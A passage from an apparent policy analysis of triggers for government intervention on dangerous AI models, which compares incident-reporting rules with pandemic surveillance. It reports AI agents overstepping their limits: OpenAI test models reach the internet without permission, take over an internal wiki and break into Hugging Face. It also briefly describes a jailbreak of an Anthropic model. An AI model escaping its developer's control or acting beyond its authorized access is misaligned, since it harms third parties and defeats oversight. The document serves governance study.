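The choice of reportable event would have mattered more than the deadline, though much of the debate about these laws concerns deadlines. The table applies three deadlines to OpenAI's own dates. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11.

| Event that starts the clock | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see a model reach the internet without permission (about May 26) | May 27 | May 29 | June 10 |
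| Staff trace a security alert to models under test (June 27) | June 28 | June 30 | July 12 |
| The company links its models to an outside break-in (July 20) | July 21 | July 23 | August 4 |

Even California's slow deadline would have given the state a month's warning in the case of the earliest event. For the last event, the fastest deadline would have produced a report the same day OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

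This is easier to see in hindsight than it was in May. The cost-loss rule supports a low threshold for reporting because reading a report takes little effort, although models under test often probe their surroundings, and an agency that received every such report might soon start ignoring them. The bigger weakness is that the reporting clock starts when the company understands what it has seen. The 24-hour duty to notify WHO has the same flaw.

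OpenAI has since adopted a rule that partly addresses this. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a decision-forcing trigger with a time limit and a default. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A federal rule could also require a call to a government agency whenever staff cannot show in that time that an alert is false.

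### Rules that wait for harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) had already described the general problem. It compared the EU and California rules with its own eight-part framework, which it tested on ten incidents. These included a state-sponsored spying campaign, a wave of sexual deepfakes and an alleged ricin plot, but none of the break-ins from the summer of 2026.

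Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize both laws for usually requiring a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer already knows of the danger. If thieves copy a model's weights, California requires a report only if death or injury follows. The developer knows about the theft on the first day, but the harm might occur months later on somebody else's computers, and the company might never learn of it. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation in three situations, whether or not anyone has been hurt: a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals its weights, or the developer loses control of it. They took the idea from WHO's list of diseases for which even a single case must be reported.

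They also found that the laws assess each incident separately. Four break-ins at one company, each too small to report, would remain unreportable even if they had the same cause. European financial regulation handles this better by requiring banks to count related computer failures together. A similar rule for AI would have suited Anthropic's four incidents, which all took place in tests built by the same outside partner.

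A third criticism is that some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These cases would never meet a trigger based on single events but would always meet one based on the mere presence of harm. Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate, much as health agencies detect a bad influenza season.

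Their framework does not settle where the threshold should be. Under it, five of the ten incidents needed an international response, two warranted an alert, and the other three, including the ricin plot, were discarded. The test was whether other countries had to act, so a national agency would presumably want to hear about more of the incidents. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify as a loss of control, and the unauthorized internet access in May might too.

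### How disease control dealt with hidden evidence

Governments have concealed outbreaks for reasons that could also apply to companies, such as fear of lost business and embarrassment. People in China's Guangdong province began falling ill with SARS in November 2002. China informed WHO on February 11, 2003, a day after WHO had asked about rumors of an outbreak, and it kept understating the number of cases in Beijing until April. Its initial silence broke no international reporting rule, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In August 2026, California's official similarly faced a serious event that was not on the list of reportable events.

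Unofficial reports did much to end the concealment. In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. Within weeks officials had raised the city's count from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. Travelers had also carried the virus to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, so laboratories outside mainland China could study it regardless of what the Chinese government disclosed. The 2005 Regulations later gave WHO explicit power to follow up unofficial reports.

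Indonesia, by contrast, stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories in late 2006, although it had more human deaths from the virus than almost any other country. Its health minister objected that poor countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them. Without samples, other countries could not check whether the virus was adapting to people or whether their candidate vaccines still matched it. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree that countries would share their viruses and that companies using WHO's laboratory network would help pay for it and promise vaccines, drugs or other benefits in return. Sharing became more dependable, but a government that refuses still faces no real penalty.

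Both kinds of concealment have occurred in AI. OpenAI's silence about the wiki resembles the early months of SARS, when outsiders did not know there was anything to ask about. The disputes after the Hugging Face disclosure are more like Indonesia's, because the event was public but the company controlled the material needed to assess it. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' behavior. According to Casar's letter, they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected that the company had dictated the terms of its own audit.

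### Which remedies carry over

Of the practices used in pandemic surveillance, the use of unofficial reports carries over best to AI. Employees, victims and outside researchers revealed much of what the public learned that summer. California's law protects whistleblowers at AI companies (California Legislature, 2025), but it mainly covers reports of catastrophic dangers and violations of that law, so an employee who had reported the wiki takeover might not have been protected. A federal law should protect people who report near misses or any event on the notification list. An agency would also need a power like the one WHO gained in 2005, so that it could ask a company about a rumor and demand an answer by a set date.

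**Outside laboratories** are harder to copy for AI. A virus leaves its country inside travelers, but an unreleased model normally stays with its developer, and Anthropic's case shows that even the victims of a break-in may not notice it. Outside testing therefore depends on access that the developer grants. American and British government testers already have some access, under voluntary arrangements that Anthropic has praised. In the British case in August, the institute saw the model misbehave directly and did not have to wait for a report. But testers who see a model for a few days before release would not have seen OpenAI's research prototype. Lawmakers responded to the OpenAI break-in with one bill for accredited independent audits and another that would let federal authorities halt models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill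 switch'* (2026).

**Exchanging evidence for benefits** has hardly been tried with AI companies. Government could offer threat intelligence, help with security or some protection from liability to developers that share test records early. That protection would need limits, or a company could escape liability for its own recklessness just by reporting it. The influenza agreement suggests that an exchange works better for routine sharing than in an emergency where the holder of the evidence has something to lose.

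**Resident inspectors** have no close equivalent in influenza control. The model is nuclear power, where federal inspectors work full time at every American plant. An inspector at OpenAI with the right to read security alerts could have learned of the June 27 alert the same day, two weeks before the break-in. That inspector might still have agreed with the responders who let the test continue. Inspectors can also grow too close to the staff they watch, and they would see valuable trade secrets. But the program would be small, because only a few companies train frontier models. Of these remedies, only this one would have shown a federal official the early evidence without relying on the company to recognize it or an employee to take a risk.

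## Federal action without published triggers: June 2026

On June 12, 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. Officials acted after another company reported a flaw, and they had published no threshold that could have warned anyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their models for government testing.

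### The executive order of June 2

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way" of American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

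The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does the government's electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The Commerce Department, which took the action of June 12, has only a consulting role. The threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

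Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although news reports generally described this as 30 days before public release. If those partners received a model two weeks before the public, the government could first see it 44 days before the public did. A developer could also offer only three days of access, or none.

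The order has no instructions for responding to a bad test result. If the NSA found that a model could break into power companies unaided, the order would not require anyone to delay the release, warn the companies or make a decision. It includes some defensive measures, such as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and help getting cybersecurity tools for rural hospitals and local utilities. Agencies were to start on these within 30 days, whatever the tests showed.

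The section on frontier models also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves every power that agencies already have by law. An agency that could restrict a model under an older law could still do so.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted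 to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. War on the Rocks describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

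The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, that the letter was a last resort after officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

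Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

If Anthropic is right about the other models, the withdrawal is hard to justify under the cost-loss rule. Withdrawing a model prevents almost no loss if attackers can do the same thing with another model still on sale. Officials may have feared that a technique for getting past one safeguard could soon give access to Fable 5's stronger abilities. That fear was reasonable for a model that had been public for three days, and it would justify a short suspension with a date for retesting, but the letter set no end date.

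### An old power and a new use

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export license, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions it relied on this time. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items at unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

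Lutnick cited that risk of diversion as his reason, without giving the facts behind it. Mayer Brown thinks the risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the military intelligence rule covers particular countries, while the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

It is also doubtful whether someone who types a question into a model on Anthropic's servers has received an export. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government's best reply may be that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number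 of questions and trains its own model on the answers. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

### A request to OpenAI

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices and would restrict the model to partners the government approved. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and said it expected a broad release within weeks.

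The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Officials approved customers case by case, using criteria they did not disclose. OpenAI had been showing them the model for a month, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company described the arrangement as voluntary. It may have been voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models overnight.

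The request came before release, when a restriction disrupts customers much less than a recall would. But it limited only who could buy the model. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 Sol internally, and two weeks later that model was among those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Which parts of a trigger existed

The table breaks the order and the two actions down into the parts of a trigger. "None known" means that no such rule has become public, though officials may have had a private one.

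| Part | Executive order | Action against Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Secret: classified cyber tests | Partly public: a jailbreak, known mostly from Anthropic's account | Secret: what officials saw in previews |
| Threshold | Secret: the NSA director sets it | None known | None known |
| Source of the data | Public: models that developers submit | Partly public: Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment | Public: OpenAI's previews |
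| Decision-maker | Public: NSA director | Public after a leak: commerce secretary | Public through the press: two White House offices |
| Measure | Public: early access for government, but nothing after a bad result | Public after a leak: license for all foreign access | Public: approved customers only |
| Time limit | Public: up to 30 days of access, but no deadline for a decision | None: in force until further notice | None: "coming weeks" |
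| Standing down | None | None stated beforehand | Vague: no new concerns in testing |

The threshold and the stand-down rule are the weakest rows. On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick about many of the same gaps. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the evidence threshold, the technical evaluations, the date officials first raised their concern, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide.

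According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, declined at a House hearing in July to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. He added that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

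Anthropic reported on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers came to think highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the withdrawal. They may have come to this view only after June 12, or another agency may have disagreed. The unpublished assessment would presumably show which explanation is right.

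### What would have counted as grounds for lifting the order

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks, and kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends on who uses the model and vetted users need fewer safeguards. But in that case, officials might have been able to exempt the same defenders on June 12.

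By the end of June, several things had changed that could each have justified lifting the order:

- Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.
- CAISI had tested the safeguards.
- Anthropic had found that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done.
- Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

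The first two items on the list concern the flaw, and the third suggests that the order was never necessary. The promises, which Lutnick's June 30 letter cites, mostly concern Anthropic's future conduct. A company facing a similar order could not tell from this whether to spend the first week retraining a classifier, testing competitors' models or negotiating. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) also found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

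Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for this and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

A usable rule could have been short. For example, CAISI would retest the model within ten days, and the order would lapse if the technique no longer worked or if models already on sale could do the same. The secretary would have to give written reasons to keep the order in force after that.

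Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, because governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The draft scale has four criteria. Two cover what an attacker gains, based on how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it enables. The other two cover how soon it could cause harm, based on how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. This is similar to CDC's separate ratings for severity and transmissibility. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score near the bottom on the first criterion. The draft commits Anthropic to begin countermeasures immediately for the worst class of jailbreak, but it doesn't specify any government measures.

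### What a developer could have predicted on June 1

On June 1 there was no executive order, and the president had just postponed one for fear of slowing the industry. His administration had also dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights under export control, and the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software was not an export. A careful developer would have expected officials to ask for early access and perhaps a delay, but would have had little reason to expect a worldwide recall of a model the government had helped test.

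The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote the day after the order that some scholars had foreseen the use of export controls, but that the possibility had not been shaping AI companies' decisions. By the end of June, developers could infer that releasing a model with strong cyber abilities without the government's clear consent was risky, and that a competitor's report could be enough to prompt government action. They still could not tell how strong a model or how serious a jailbreak had to be to prompt it.

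This uncertainty harms safety as well as business. A company that knows the threshold can strengthen its safeguards before reaching it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do under their own frameworks. If the threshold is unknown, the company can only maintain good relations with officials and hope they don't intervene. It also has less reason to publish jailbreaks its own staff discover, since one such report led to a recall.

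### The framework that stayed secret

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it by September, but that officials had largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication.

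The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reported on November 1 that the office had withheld all 30 of its records, citing national security among its reasons.

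Two days before the action against Anthropic, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the Commerce Department's model testers to stop publishing their findings on leading models. Outsiders trying to check a federal decision would therefore have neither the rule behind it nor the government's test results.

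### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The best support for this view is Kessler's statement at the July hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. Because this warns companies of penalties for staying out, the framework is hardly voluntary.

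However, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, OpenAI agreed to its limits without a legal order, and the government is known to have compelled only one company. Nobody has tested what would happen to a developer that refused to take part. Anthropic's case doesn't show this, because it received the letter despite having cooperated with government testing before the launch.

"Licensing" seems to describe the effect fairly, since a developer now has good reason to seek approval before a major release, but it does not fit the procedure. An ordinary licensing system has an application, published criteria and usually a deadline and an appeal. The government has shown that it can block a model, but it has not publicly offered developers any of these protections.

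Others like the order's design but object that it is optional. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order creates the basic structure of a workable system but does not make that system mandatory. Anthropic, which takes a similar position, repeated on the day it lost its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards.

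This seems right but incomplete. The order names a decision-maker, requires a threshold and gives testers time with a model before others get it, all of which a binding system would need. But the lack of required responses to what testers find matters at least as much as the fact that participation is voluntary. If Congress only made participation compulsory, developers would have to submit their models, but officials would still have no duty to act on the findings.

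### The case for secrecy and speed

The administration had some good reasons to act quickly and in private. Anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public, so publishing the full evidence on June 12 could have spread the technique. Ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment, would take too long when a dangerous model is already on sale. Kessler also told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

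There is another reason for secrecy that does not apply to influenza plans. A developer that knows the exact test can train its model to score just below the limit, whereas a virus does not change because CDC publishes a threshold of 20% of household members. A foreign intelligence service can also learn from the test which attacks American officials fear most. The test questions should therefore probably stay classified, and perhaps the passing score as well.

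These reasons don't apply to the rest of the trigger. The government could publish who decides, how long they have, which measures they may impose and what retest would end them, without helping attackers. The Commerce Department could even publish a technical threshold. Mayer Brown suggests placing the models of concern in the export rules' existing temporary category for newly controlled technology, so that all developers would know what level of ability worries the government.

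The government can act quickly without improvising. The letter took effect at once because an older law allowed it, and it could have taken effect just as fast under criteria written in May. The delay came in the 18 days after the letter, when officials and Anthropic had to work out what would count as a solution. A rule for standing down would have settled much of that in advance, and defenders who relied on Mythos 5 might have regained access to it sooner.

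## Triggers in proposed federal laws and existing state laws

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward several bills and outlines that would let the government stop a dangerous AI model, and Anthropic had given lawmakers its own draft. None of these proposals is law. They differ mostly in what must happen before officials may step in.

### Who has proposed what

The FRONTIER Act is the proposal with the most detailed public text. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. Seven weeks later, Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced its part on frontier models as a separate bill (*Congress moves at tech pace*). LegiScan (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

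The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would leave stronger state laws in place. The provisions discussed below are from the July text.

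Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

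The two newest proposals go further. Three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and are still asking for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

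A Politico report made Anthropic's draft public in October, and Tom's Hardware summarized the report in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft is a legal version of proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June.

The table's entries for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill itself, and the rest come from announcements and news reports. "Not stated" means only that those accounts do not mention the point.

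| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced July 23, in committee, since revised | Introduced December 3 | Outline, not yet introduced | Introduced July 23 | Draft given to lawmakers |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Advanced" models | Frontier models | A federal cyber agency would decide | Not stated |
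| Event that permits intervention | Finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A planned release | "Serious and immediate danger" | Emergencies such as loss of control | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Government, with a new regulator in Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Commerce Department |
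| What may be ordered | Suspend or restrict training, release or internal use | No release without approval | Stop the model | Slow, suspend or shut down the system | Block the release |
| How fast | Takes effect on delivery, but no deadline for deciding | Not stated | Not stated, and most of the act would start after 18 months | Not stated | Not stated |
| How it ends | Lapses after 45 or 90 days, with a hearing and court review | Not stated | "Due process" promised | Not stated | Not stated |

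### An emergency order with an end date

The FRONTIER Act includes much of what the June letter to Anthropic lacked. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary of Commerce would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The secretary could base the order on a preliminary judgment, and it would bind the developer on receipt. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold one and rule. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

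A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once they are met. If a developer applies to have an order lifted, the secretary has 14 days to answer. Under these rules, a provisional order served on June 12 would have expired by July 27, and Anthropic could have required a written answer by June 26.

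The secretary could also limit an order to particular users, uses or channels of access, so vetted defenders might keep using a model after the public loses access. By default, the order covers modified copies and later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers, since these would otherwise be an easy way around it.

Court review is the weak part. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and then lapse, no court would rule on whether it had been justified. The actual restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, less than half that period.

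The bill also tries to prevent improvised orders by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But the limit depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's stated reason in June was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary who gave the same reason could argue that the limit did not apply and send another letter with no hearing or end date.

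### Counting the computing power used in training

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and the FRONTIER Act copies it. The European Union's main threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁵.

Engineers can estimate the number in two ways. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token, a short piece of text:

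operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. But the FRONTIER Act and California's law also count later training, including reinforcement learning. If this later training took another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would be covered.

An inspector could use chip purchases, electricity bills and job logs to judge whether a developer's figure for training compute is plausible. Suppose a cluster has 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. The cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The developer also knows roughly what the total will be before training starts, so this threshold can bring a model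 under the law months before anyone can test it.

Total training computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra presumably both exceed 10²⁶ operations, yet one failed every run on the UK's hardest cyber range and the other succeeded in every run. The total excludes the computation customers use when they run a model, although letting a model work for longer can make it more capable. A developer could also train a small model on a large one's answers, and on the most natural reading, only the small model's own training would count.

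Training methods also improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act directs the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to consider such advances, but allows the threshold only to be raised. A regulator who found that smaller models had become dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law.

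When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which compared bills in California, New York and Michigan. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses a computing threshold.

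Defenders of these thresholds would argue that they only determine who has to do the paperwork. This is a good defense of SB 53, which mainly requires covered developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some staff time. The defense is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because a model below the threshold would also be exempt from the act's emergency orders.

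The bill also sets financial thresholds for its heavier duties, and these leave another gap. A developer would need an outside evaluator only if, over three years, it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need one, even though all of its risk would come from models that outsiders never see.

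### Waiting for an evaluator's finding

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies above those limits would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would review the company's models, including those used only internally. It would report to the government at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favorable assessment no longer held. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

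This is close to a decision-forcing trigger, but the referral is only "for consideration of an emergency order", and the secretary has no deadline for considering it. An evaluator could report a dangerous model and hear nothing for two months while the developer released it.

The evaluator's standard is also odd because it can pass a developer that leaves out safeguards worth buying. A developer passes if its safeguards ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another $100 million of safeguards would halve the risk, they are worth buying under the cost-loss rule whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.02%, and here it is fifty times that. But the bill's standard would not require them, because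 the model passes without them.

Critics doubt that there will be enough competent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this concern in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) about a blueprint for federal rules that relied partly on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. It argued that a requirement to test models before release would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute also questioned whether the country needs to build a private assessment industry from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers and government testers might be faster and more independent.

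Evaluators may not be independent, because the developer chooses and pays them. The FRONTIER Act requires conflict-of-interest rules, and the government could revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. An evaluator that had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix would keep its license, which gives evaluators a reason to report problems. But they would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster they had failed to foresee, so losing the license would be the main penalty for carelessness.

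Supporters answer that written rules would become outdated even faster than evaluators' methods. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers expert evaluators to rules tied to a model's size or training cost. Anthropic's decision to stop specifying its tests in advance gives their argument some support.

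That argument justifies flexible tests, but not omitting a deadline for the official who receives the results, since a new model would not make the deadline outdated.

### Harm done and harm threatened

Anthropic's draft uses figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the scale of harm that would justify blocking a release. According to Tom's Hardware, the government could block a release only if the model "poses a risk of causing" harm on that scale, so the government could act before anyone had died.

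The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures in the same way. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving someone help with a weapon, including a cyber weapon, that public sources do not give; attacking computers or committing a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

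State reporting duties mostly require actual harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June federal draft dropped this requirement. The FRONTIER Act partly restores it, but also makes "loss of control" and unauthorized access to a model's weights reportable even if no one is injured. Developers must report within 72 hours of having facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the internal takeover that OpenAI's staff found on July 5 counted as loss of control, the company would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

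A trigger based on harm already done acts too late almost by definition. Newsom accepted this even as he vetoed SB 1047, writing, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A trigger based on threatened harm is much better, but it can still act too late if officials have to show that the harm is close.

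The FRONTIER Act does not make clear how close a catastrophe must be before the secretary can act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm, a "present" one could be any foreseeable and material risk that exists today. On that literal reading, the secretary could act against a capable model years before it hurt anyone. A court might instead give "imminent" its own meaning and require signs that an attack is near. The drafters could resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence.

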